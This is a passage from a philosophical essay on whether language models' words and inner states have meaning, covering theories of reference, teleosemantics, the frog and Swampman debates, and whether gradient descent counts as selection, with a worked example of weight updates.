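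They also explain how chatbots can be useful if their output is meaningless. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. The reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer would be obviously false if it meant the sports equipment. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer. They call the meaning that the reader gives it "ersatz meaning". This works well enough for answers that somebody reads, but not for goals that guide a system without anyone reading them.

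### Concepts shared through language

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposed a way for machines to share human concepts without experiencing what those concepts are about. His example is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do, though it has never had a headache or seen a rash. Butlin relies on social externalism, which extends Putnam's point about elms and beeches from words to concepts. Tyler Burge, who developed the view along with Putnam, gives the example of someone who suspects they have arthritis in their thigh. The suspicion is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints, but it is still about arthritis.

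Philosophers disagree about how other people's words come to have this influence. Butlin considers three proposals and argues that each would work for the chatbot.

On the deference proposal, expert usage determines what a concept is about, because non-experts are ready to accept correction. Butlin requires only this readiness, which a machine could have without forming any explicit intention. Suppose a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on a patient's arm a tattoo, and the patient corrects it. If the chatbot then changes how it uses the word, that is a reason to say it has the concept of a tattoo.

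*Uses that are bound to co-refer.* When people hear "shingles" twice in a conversation, they normally take it for granted that both uses are about the same disease. On this proposal, a word and many people's concepts belong to one tradition and share one content when people treat them all this way. The chatbot would join the tradition by treating its own symbol for shingles and the patient's word as bound to refer to the same thing.

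Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold that a concept is about whatever its owner uses it to keep track of. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call can still keep track of curlews by relying on a friend who can, much as a scientist relies on an instrument. In the same way, the chatbot could keep track of headaches through a symbol that becomes active when patients say they have one. Occasional errors would not rule this out, since people make them too.

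The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the system has concepts. These mechanisms determine what a concept is about in a system that already has concepts, and Butlin argued only that a chatbot with a job to do in the world could have them. He denied that GPT-3 had concepts, because of what its developers had trained it to do, though Grindrod reports that he has since modified his position. The individual mechanisms also have problems. A chatbot that accepts every correction, including the wrong ones, is deferring to whoever spoke last rather than to the experts. A symbol that becomes active when patients report headaches tracks the reports at least as closely as the headaches, so tracking alone does not determine which it is about.

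### Looking at the words and not the mind

Grindrod takes two theories of how public words get their meaning and applies them to models. These theories require less of each user than theories of inner content do, because the language already exists when the user comes to it. Grindrod thinks that philosophers have been asking the wrong question by looking for something that would give a model's inner states content, and doubts that they will find it in prediction.

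Evans provides one in work that followed his discussion of Madagascar. He divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers can recognise the bearer, deal with it directly and put new information about it into circulation. Consumers only take over information that is already circulating, but they still refer in the fullest sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. He cites studies that prompted models to sort the names in a text, as evidence that they store the right sort of information. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, the model has to identify Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. Early results were promising, even for older models such as BERT and GPT-2.

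Millikan's theory requires even less of the user. She explains words as habits that survive because speakers benefit from how hearers respond, and hearers benefit from responding that way. Millikan calls this a stabilizing function. Grammatical forms have functions too. Statements serve to produce beliefs in the hearer, and imperatives to produce compliance. On this theory, a word gets its meaning from its lineage, regardless of what, if anything, the speaker has in mind. The ant's trail has no such lineage, because the function of the words played no part in producing it. Grindrod argues that the function of words does play a part in producing a model's text, because pretraining picks up the factors that led people to use a word when they did. A program that only chose the most likely word to follow the previous one would miss most of these factors.

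Sita's bat is a problem for both theories. Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod drops that requirement and so needs another way to determine what an ambiguous word refers to. One candidate is Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what an earlier word referred to. This would settle the meaning of "bat" if the next sentence mentions wings, but it helps less with words such as "that". Grindrod concedes that philosophers who explain reference without intentions usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what is in plain view, and a text-only model has little or no access to any of these.

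### The designers' intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* abandons the causal chain and locates the intention in the people who built the system. A thermostat that reads "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth if the room is that warm, although the thermostat intends nothing, because its makers designed it to do this. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's designers likewise set out to build something that gives true answers to questions, and that because they succeeded, its sentences are true or false. A name in those sentences works roughly as it did on the theory that Kripke attacked, as shorthand for a very detailed description, which the model builds from the words that appear around the name.

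This last part brings back Kripke's objection, since the description may fit somebody else, as it did when Luke wrote about Peano. Some of the evidence is also weak, because part of the essay's account of how the model works relies on ChatGPT's own explanations.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a different objection. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to use as a chatbot. If designers' intentions supplied the meaning, only the second team's model would produce meaningful text, which seems odd. Wheeler could perhaps accept this, since a thermometer painted on a stage set does not indicate the temperature. But relying on designers' intentions is a serious weakness in an account of goals. The goals that worry people most are ones that no designer intended, so there is no intention to determine what they are about.

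### A theory that was built for people

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, would not be surprised that models fit these theories badly, since philosophers developed the theories by studying only humans. The intention to preserve a name's reference may be just the human way of doing something that other systems do differently. They therefore propose to abstract from the human details enough to cover machines, but not so much that the theory becomes uninformative.

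Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applicants and classes one of them, Lucie, as high risk. SmartCredit has never named anything and has no intention of using a term as others do. They replace the original naming in Kripke's account with the network's training. Programmers label past cases "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function compares the network's outputs with the labels, and training adjusts the network to score better. This process ties its output to the property of being high risk. Borrowing from Evans, they say the output is about Lucie in particular because she is the dominant source of the information SmartCredit has been given.

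A theory like this can use different scoring functions, and the choice can change what an output means. Suppose SmartCredit gives a 1% chance that a borrower is high risk, and the borrower is in fact high risk. If the output had been 0.1%, the penalty would have been less than 2% higher under the Brier score but 50% higher under log-loss, both common scoring functions. Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which the output means "high risk" on a theory tied to the Brier score, but "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk" on a theory tied to log-loss. To choose between such theories, they ask which would give the people who use SmartCredit the most knowledge. The answer can depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and on what the bank does with the results.

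So the output's meaning depends partly on its readers, which is the hardest part of the proposal to accept. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog has not used the English word. Dependence on readers may be acceptable for a credit score, which exists for people to use. It is much harder to accept that the goal of the clinic's system could change because the manager found a new use for its log.

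### A name that no training text contains

All these proposals rely on people having already used the words in question. Lederman and Mahowald describe a case where the name is new. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

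The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the task went as intended, nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training texts. Lederman and Mahowald look for another human source and find none they think is adequate. Feedback training is not essential, since they expect models without it could do the task well enough. The person who typed the prompt may have intended the name to refer to whomever the text describes, but a random process could have produced the same prompt, and the reply would seem to refer just as well. They consider the reader's intentions the most promising source, but relying on those raises the frog example again.

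People introduce a new name by intending it for something. If GPT-4 has intentions, it could have introduced "Marion Starlight" in the same way, and there is no puzzle. If it has none, either the name refers to nobody or philosophers need a new theory of how names begin. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They understand these attitudes according to interpretationism, on which a system has them if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. The supposition must be easy to apply and give accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. Supposing that a friend wants coffee passes this test because it predicts, among other things, that the friend won't want more after drinking a lot of it. Supposing that an apple wants to fall fails because it predicts nothing beyond the fall. The test doesn't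 require consciousness or much intelligence, and on many views fish have beliefs and desires.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks. Kripke allowed that a description can fix what a name refers to, and the description of Marion Starlight consists of words that already refer. But much of it also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and were guillotined on the same day. If GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the first fact, the name refers to him. If it only added one plausible fact to another, perhaps nothing determines which of them it was writing about. If a model's workings are open to inspection, researchers could try to find out by checking whether a representation of Robespierre is active before the first fact appears, and whether replacing it with one of Danton changes the facts that follow.

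Lederman and Mahowald's second example avoids this problem. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. There is no doubt about which thing the names are for, but the picture is itself made of text, so the example does not show that a model can name something outside text.

### From a sentence that refers to a system that wants

Boxes of vaccine carry an instruction to keep the contents refrigerated. The boxes don't want anything, but the words on them refer to vaccine, and it is clear what would count as following the instruction. On Millikan's theory, the imperative's function is to get a reader to comply.

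The sentence "Keep the vaccines cold", stored in the clinic's system, could be of the same sort. Proposals that explain reference without the speaker's intentions make this possibility harder to rule out, because they rely on things that a printed label also has, such as a history of use, a function, a designer and readers. The possibility remains even if the system writes "I want the vaccines to stay cold". Asked for a story, the same model could have a villain say "I want the vaccines to spoil", and "vaccines" would still refer to vaccines.

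If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model intends at most to predict the next token, it has no goal concerning vaccines, even if its words refer to them. Lederman and Mahowald would look at what the system does. Suppose it turns up the cooling when the temperature rises, calls an engineer when that fails, and asks the manager to move the vials when the engineer cannot come. It is reasonable to say that the system wants something, because we can then predict what it will do next. But this doesn't settle whether it wants the vaccines to be cold or only wants readings of 5 °C.

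## How a history of selection gives an inner state its content

A system's present behaviour may not settle whether it aims for cold vaccines or low thermometer readings. According to teleosemantics, the answer depends on the system's history of selection. *Mental Representation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dates the first full version of the theory to a 1984 book by Ruth Millikan. Philosophers developed its versions mainly for animals and for descriptive states, such as perceptions and beliefs, so applying them to goals requires some further argument.

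### The problem of error

Teleosemantics can be understood as a repair to a simpler theory, which says that a mental state is about whatever causes it, much as smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because both cats and small foxes cause her state, the simpler theory implies that its content is that there is a cat or a small fox in front of her, which is true. Joan could never be wrong, because anything that set off the state by mistake would become part of what the state is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

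A state is descriptive only if it can be wrong. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. For this to be a mistake, something has to connect the person's state to cats and not to paper. What caused the state on that occasion cannot provide this connection, because the cause was paper.

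### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most teleosemanticists explain the difference by history. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the noise contributed nothing to that success. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect that explains why hearts persisted.

This gives a standard by which a heart can fail. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. A function can even go unfulfilled nearly every time. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs, although nearly all of them die without doing so. The standard is a fact about history, so it does not imply that anybody designed hearts or that hearts have a duty to pump.

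In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X produces Z and X is there because it produces Z. Suppose a man grips a pole and cannot let go because an electric current is running through him. His grip persists because it lets the current through, so conducting electricity is its function on Wright's definition. Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids this result by appealing to natural selection. An organ's function is whatever such organs did for an animal's ancestors that caused selection to favour the genes behind them. Some philosophers add that only fairly recent selection counts, so flying is no longer the function of penguins' flippers, though they descend from wings that birds used for flying.

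Teleosemantics extends this standard to signals, and it allows a signal to have a definite meaning even if it is wrong most of the time. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau supposes, without claiming that it is true, that most eagle calls are false alarms set off by clouds and aeroplanes. The call still means that there is an eagle, because looking up has saved monkeys only when there was one. False alarms persist because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal.

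### Four accounts of one frog

Philosophers who agree that functions give states their content still disagree about how, and they have debated this largely through the example of a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, cells in its visual system fire and its tongue shoots out. In a pond, the thing is usually an insect. If somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, was the signal from its visual system wrong?

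Millikan's theory implies that it was. She treats every representation as a message from a producer, here the visual system, to a consumer, here the mechanism that controls the tongue. The message's content depends on the consumer's function and on the conditions the consumer needed to succeed. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it fed ancestral frogs when there was food in front of them. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time.

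Critics object that besides food, the frog needed oxygen, an insect that carried no disease, and no hungry crow nearby. Oxygen is easy to exclude from the signal's content, because it was there whether or not the signal occurred. Millikan excludes the rest by replying that for the signal to be about disease or crows, the visual system would have to pick up something that carried information about them, and it doesn't. This reply may not work, because a small, dark, moving shape is almost as much a sign of healthy food as it is of food.

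Papineau's account is similar but gives more weight to success. A state represents the condition that would ensure the behaviour it prompts achieves its end. But snapping has a series of ends. It catches the insect, which fills the stomach, which puts nutrients into the blood, which helps the frog to breed. Papineau chooses among them by comparing the frog with the heart. If the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed, the heart is not at fault, since its specific job is only to pump. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow. So the signal represents a flying insect in a certain direction, and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Papineau had earlier thought that the signal's content was indeterminate, because the signal could equally well belong to a stomach-filling or a digestive system. He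 changed his mind when he saw how to apply Neander's idea of a specific job.

Neander reached the opposite conclusion about the pellet. On her theory, a sensory state is about whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to, and evolution can favour only a sensitivity that earlier animals had. No frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, or to whether something is a fly. She concludes that the signal is about something small, dark and moving, so it is correct when the pellet goes by. The signal can still be wrong, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

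Light from the pellet also sets off the signal, so Neander has to explain why the signal is not about light. She answers that the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. She also argues that her account fits the science of vision, which normally assumes that animals register the surface features of things before anything deeper. Papineau thinks her account rests on the mistaken assumption that a healthy animal cannot misrepresent something merely because its surroundings are unhelpful.

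Fred Dretske started from what a state indicates. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background conditions, it never occurs without that condition. Indication therefore cannot be mistaken, but a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Dretske found a difficulty in certain marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets have gone wrong if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured magnets that indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field, so it does not settle which of the two is their function.

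In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state is definitely about a distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new signs of that thing, because then the state can't be about a fixed list of signs. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general condition, but he still thought that a state's content could explain behaviour only if the creature had learned the behaviour. Suppose an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates that there is a peanut on the right. The light causes a state in the animal, and learning gave that state control of the reaching because the state also indicates the peanut.

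The frog's snapping is largely inborn, so Dretske's approach is least useful here. Under Dretske's 1986 standard, nothing settles whether the signal is about insects or dark specks. Under his 1988 standard, natural selection may have given the signal the function of indicating something, but what it indicates does not explain why the frog snaps. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, thinks Dretske was wrong to confine such explanations to learned behaviour, though his own theory draws a good deal on Dretske's account of learning.

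### Selection within a lifetime

If selection worked only on genes, teleosemantics would apply to very little of what people think. As Papineau says, evolution has not selected any genes for the belief that the Mets will win the World Series. Teleosemanticists have several ways to explain the content of such beliefs.

One way to explain how a new state can have content is to say that it gets its function from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's colour-changing system has the function of matching the skin to the background. On a branch of an unusual brown, the skin's new colour has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before. Honeybees dance to show other bees the direction and distance of nectar. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical, but a dance at that angle would still have a meaning, because the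 whole system of dances evolved to match angles with directions. Papineau explains new thoughts in the same way, as new combinations of concepts that already have functions.

Papineau suggests that concepts get their functions from learning. When experience strengthens one response and weakens another, the response that survives has the function of producing the effects that made it survive. Habits that children pick up from their parents can also spread because they benefit the people who have them.

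Millikan says that learning can itself be a form of selection, but that learned states can also get their functions from the mechanism that produced them. Babies seem to have an inborn mechanism for recognising people by their faces. When a baby uses it to learn the features of her father, Abe, the new state has the function of recognising Abe. Shea agrees that this works for faces, but points out that much human learning is less specialised. Someone who hears a loon may learn its call through a mechanism that evolved only to find patterns in sensory input. That mechanism's purpose does not determine whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

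### Shea's account

Shea is concerned with simple states, such as those that guide a person's arm towards a target, and leaves aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. He thinks the point of saying that the simple states represent things is to explain success and failure, so a theory of content should start with an account of what counts as success. He calls the outcomes that count as success "task functions".

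An outcome is a task function only if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to various inputs and under various relevant conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder, for example, reaches the nuts even when the wind shakes the branch and the feeder has a collar to keep squirrels off. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the organism alive. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, making the parent smile becomes a task function, regardless of how clapping affected anyone's ancestors. An *E. coli* bacterium that tumbles in a new direction when it meets a harmful chemical has survived partly because it does so. Shea also allows deliberate design to take the place of stabilisation, but design cannot explain where content comes from in the first place, because a designer's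 thoughts already have content.

Inner states get their content from how they bring about such outcomes, which they can do through two kinds of relation to the world. The simpler is correlation. An inner state F carries usable information about a condition G if it raises the probability of G throughout some region, so that P(G|F) > P(G), or lowers it throughout that region. It must do so for the same reason across the whole region. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of a harmful bacterium, and the same green on leaves happens to be a sign of an unrelated poison. Someone who learns the sign from meat and then avoids the leaves is right only by accident.

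Any state correlates with many things, so Shea needs a way to choose among them. He illustrates his method with a small vehicle that runs along a line with a charging point on it. One internal register, *r*, varies with the vehicle's position, and another, *t*, holds a value that corresponds to the charging point's position. The vehicle calculates the difference, δ = *t* − *r*, and sets its velocity accordingly, stopping when δ reaches zero. Recharging keeps the vehicle running, which stabilises this behaviour.

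Suppose the line is brighter at one end, so that *r* also correlates with brightness. That correlation helps explain how the vehicle finds the charging point, but only because brightness varies with position. The correlation with position explains the vehicle's success directly, so *r* represents position. Shea calls a correlation's explanatory role "unmediated" when it doesn't depend on a further correlation of this kind, and he holds that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. One can often identify this correlation by asking which one, if stronger, would most improve the vehicle's success. If noise disturbs *r* and the vehicle stops in the wrong place, it failed because *r* misrepresented the vehicle's position.

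The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states mirror relations among things. Distances between symbols on a map mirror distances between places, which is why people can plan a route on it. Shea's main example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region where different cells fire when the rat is in different places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to work out a route. Such correspondences are easy to find, so on Shea's account one gives states content only if the system uses it to perform its task functions.

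Shea roughly agrees with Millikan and Papineau about the frog. The frog's signal correlates with little black things and with nutritious flying objects. The correlation with little black things explains how frogs got fed only because such things are often nutritious, so the signal is about the nutritious objects. Shea reaches this result without having to identify a consumer for the signal. This helps with brains, where so many connections loop back or skip levels that it is often hard to say which part is using a signal.

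The robustness condition is meant to exclude systems that a mechanical description already explains completely. When someone pulls the trigger of a rifle, the firing pin moves and a bullet comes out. Saying that the pin represents a pull on the trigger would add nothing to that explanation. Shea later defended combining these conditions, replying to critics that they tend to occur together. Processes that stabilise behaviour favour robust outcomes, and using correlations or correspondences is a good way to achieve them.

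Some critics find the robustness requirement too weak. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in either temperature or light would count as minimally robust. Tyler Burge objects more broadly that teleosemantics attributes representations to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. Shea replies that robustness comes in degrees, and that appealing to representations explains less in marginal cases.

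### Fly, food or dark speck

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that selection cannot settle what a state is about. If all the flies in a pond, and nothing else there, were small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things did. Fodor concluded that we can describe the state's function either way, and that its content would then depend on which description we choose.

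Papineau points out that no frog ever benefited from catching a speck of dirt, and Neander points out that no frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutrition. Both are fair replies to Fodor, but they lead to different answers about the same frog with the same history. Neander illustrated the underlying difficulty with an imaginary herd of antelopes. Altered haemoglobin increases their uptake of oxygen, so they can climb higher, reach better pasture and have more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for this whole chain of effects. Similarly, selection favoured the frog's signal both because dark specks set it off and because it led to food.

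Papineau's idea of a specific job removes part of the indeterminacy, since it ends the chain of effects at the catch. But it does not obviously settle whether the catch counts as an insect or as something edible, because the tongue catches both at once. Nicholas Agar proposes a compromise that includes everything that mattered for selection in the content, so the signal is about small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez, who also proposes a compromise, thinks the signal is about something like flies, since being a fly explains why the smallness, the darkness and the nourishment go together.

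It may be better to accept some indeterminacy in creatures as simple as frogs. Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and thinks it would explain why philosophers cannot agree about the frog. He also argues that human beliefs need not be indeterminate too. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in his vehicle, where *t* could be about the charging point or a place worth reaching, since nothing in the vehicle's history has distinguished the two.

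A story by Paul Pietroski suggests what would reduce the indeterminacy. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state that occurs when they see red. This leads them to climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Theories like Millikan's imply that the brain state means there are no snorf nearby. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

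Papineau replies that this is absurd only if we imagine the kimu with more of a mind than the story gives them. A state that only takes them away from snorf might reasonably be about the absence of snorf. But if the same state also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, it would have to be about something that mattered to all these activities, which could well be redness. I think this is the best reply to the indeterminacy objection, because it explains what makes content more determinate. The frog's signal serves only to catch prey, and separate channels guide the frog around obstacles and away from threats.

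### Swampman

If content depends on history, the inner states of a creature without a history have no content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, a molecule-for-molecule replica of himself. The replica, Swampman, would go home to Davidson's family and talk about philosophy, and nobody would notice the change. But neither evolution nor learning selected anything in him. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires, and that his brain states are neither true nor false.

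Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts. They compare representation with water, which cannot exist without H2O, though in 1700 it was natural to think it could. They think crediting Swampman with thoughts is a similar mistake.

Papineau once accepted it too, but now prefers a different defence. He grants that Swampman might well have thoughts, but argues that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation consists of in the actual world, where Swampman does not exist. He admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman did turn up. Peter Schulte objects that even the possibility of a thinking Swampman is incompatible with reducing representation to selection. The objection has some force, because Papineau's concession makes history look more like the cause of representation than what it consists in. Papineau replies by comparing representation to watches. Every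 actual watch has a designer, and to understand how a watch works one has to ask what the designer meant its parts to do, even if one insists that anything portable that shows the right time is a watch, designed or not.

Other philosophers define function without appealing to history. Bence Nanay, for example, proposes that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes and brain would have functions as soon as he came into existence. Shea objects to forward-looking accounts like this because far too many effects would be useful in some circumstance or other. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes another problem with relying only on how things are now. Particles of gas have probably spelled out "1+1=2" for an instant somewhere in the universe, and that accident would mean something if looking well suited to a purpose were enough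 for meaning.

Shea's reply still requires a history, but a much shorter one. He imagines two monkeys that have just appeared in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. In Shea's view, nothing yet makes one monkey right and the other wrong. But the first monkey soon eats some grapes, which helps keep it alive and reinforces its way of reaching. From then on, its reaching can succeed or fail, and the states that guide it can be correct or incorrect. Swampman would likewise start without any content and acquire it piece by piece.

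One could object that a hungry monkey that misses a grape has failed from the first second. Shea could answer that calling it hungry already assumes that its body has functions, which is the point in dispute. Shea's version also makes it easier to accept that Swampman lacks thoughts, since he lacks them only briefly and not for a lifetime. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that his version also leaves room for language models, which were trained but did not evolve.

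## Whether gradient descent counts as selection

A language model has the kind of short history that Shea allows, because developers train it before anyone uses it. Whether that history can give its inner states functions depends on how closely training resembles natural selection. In natural selection, individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the traits that helped them do so spread. Gradient descent directly adjusts every weight in a single set, so no rival sets die out. If functions require competition, training doesn't give anything in the clinic's system the function of carrying information about vaccines.

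### What an update does

Gradient descent changes each weight *w* by the rule

Δ*w* = −η ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the target. The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases and every other weight stays the same. The minus sign means that the weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η (eta), scales how far it moves.

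A predictor with two inputs can illustrate the rule. The target *t* and the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each either +1 or −1. The first input always matches the target, while the second matches it only by chance, half the time. The output is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the loss is *L* = ½(*t* − *y*)², so each update adds η(*t* − *y*)*x*₁ to the first weight and η(*t* − *y*)*x*₂ to the second.

Suppose *w*₁ starts at 0, *w*₂ at 0.5 and η is 0.1, so the predictor at first relies entirely on the useless input. If the target and the second input are both +1, the output is 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, and both weights rise by 0.05. If the target is +1 but the second input is −1, the output is −0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so *w*₁ rises by 0.15 and *w*₂ falls by 0.15. These cases are equally common, and a target of −1 gives the same changes, so the first update raises *w*₁ by 0.1 and lowers *w*₂ by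 0.05 on average. Each average update closes a tenth of the gap between *w*₁ and 1 and removes a tenth of *w*₂. After ten average updates, *w*₁ is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and *w*₂ is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17.

The first connection grew because its input carried information about the target. If that input had matched the target only 80% of the time, *w*₁ would have approached 0.6 instead of 1, and if the match had been no better than chance, *w*₁ would have stayed at 0. Dretske's theory requires this kind of learning, in which a state gains control of an output because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets the theory's conditions. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity in the network, and training tends to preserve the weights that lead from this pattern to the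 label "panda". Dretske would have resisted the example, since he wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could have genuine intelligence, because intelligence must come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, as Dretske had already discussed networks that learn.

The arithmetic does not show what the information is about. Suppose +1 means that the vaccines are cold and −1 that they are warm, and that the developer took these targets from a log of thermometer readings. If the thermometer worked throughout training, the first input matched the readings, the log entries and the temperature of the vials equally well. The updates would have been the same whichever of these the developer had in mind, or even if the same numbers had recorded whether it rained. Training strengthened the connection because of the information it carried, but finding out what that information was about requires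 looking at where the targets came from and what else varied with them.

### A lineage without rivals

Butlin compares selection and learning more generally, finding five elements in both. The table applies them to pretraining.

| Element | Natural selection | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | One network and its weights |
| An environment | The surroundings the organisms live in | The body of training text |
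| Inputs | The conditions that face each generation | A passage of text |
| Outputs | What the organisms' traits do | Probabilities for the next token |
| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms have | The error, which determines the change to each weight |

Gradient descent in pretraining least resembles selection in the role it gives outputs, because a model's guess does not alter the text it sees next. Butlin thinks this matters a great deal for whether a system has goals. It matters less for whether the system's parts have functions, since the training error still depends on the output.

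On Butlin's account, a feature's function is to do whatever caused the process to preserve it. Like Wright's definition, this needs a limit. Otherwise a leak in a gas hose could have the function of poisoning people, since it may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. Butlin therefore follows Shea in counting only certain processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build up complicated adaptations, and both let a system achieve the same outcome in varied conditions, which a leak does not. Learning itself also has a function, which it gets from either evolution or its designers. *Learning and Selection Processes*, which defends functions that come from learning, also starts from the point that learning is an adaptation.

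Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the idea to language models. Training tends to retain configurations of weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection retains traits that increase fitness, and they take a configuration's function to depend on how it helped to reduce the loss. They see a crucial difference in that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. But they say this does not seem to matter to teleosemantics, because both processes optimise something and so provide a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

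They are right about mutation. If mutations had somehow tended to produce better hearts, hearts would still be for pumping blood. But they do not discuss the absence of a population, which is the more serious difference. *Learning and Selection* (2008), a paper about human learning, gives the best reason to think so. It adopts a definition of selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, where the interaction makes some variants leave more copies than others. Waves grind soft rocks on a beach into sand sooner than hard ones, so eventually most of the remaining rocks are hard. This is only sorting, and nobody would conclude that a rock's hardness is for surviving the waves. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and hard rocks had more of them, hardness could have a function.

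The same paper proposes three conditions that a copy or descendant must meet. It must share some properties with its source, the source must cause it to exist, and it must have some of the shared properties because the source had them. The successive sets of weights in a training run arguably meet all three. Each set comes from the one before, differs from it slightly, and would have been different if its predecessor had been. But in gradient descent each set has exactly one successor, so no variant leaves more descendants than another.

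The lack of copying probably shouldn't disqualify gradient descent. *Learning and Selection* requires copying because it allows later members of a lineage to have a characteristic as a result of what that characteristic did for earlier members. Rocks have no such history, since whatever made a rock hard had nothing to do with surviving the waves. By contrast, the weight of 0.65 in the example resulted from ten corrections, each of which depended on how the previous weights had performed. The paper also objects that people acquire many beliefs without trial and error, as when someone reads that Paris is the capital of France and remembers it. That objection has less force against a language model in pretraining, because even this fact enters its weights through the correction of errors.

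The first update differs from natural selection in a subtler way. The useful connection started with a weight of 0, so it had not contributed to the output. The rule strengthened it because a slightly stronger connection would have reduced the loss, which can be calculated from the derivative without trying the stronger connection. In natural selection, a helpful variant has to exist and do some good before it can spread. Neander's definition concerns what an organ did for an animal's ancestors, so it does not fit the first update. Something like it fits the later updates, when the connection was already reducing the error. Dretske's theory fits from the start, because the input carried its information before the connection had any strength. It is therefore easier to count gradient descent as a source of content on Dretske's version of teleosemantics than on versions that depend on the success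 of ancestors.

### The equations of evolution

One could also ask whether the mathematics of the two processes is really so different. Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s describes how the average traits of a population change under selection:

Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ln *W̄*

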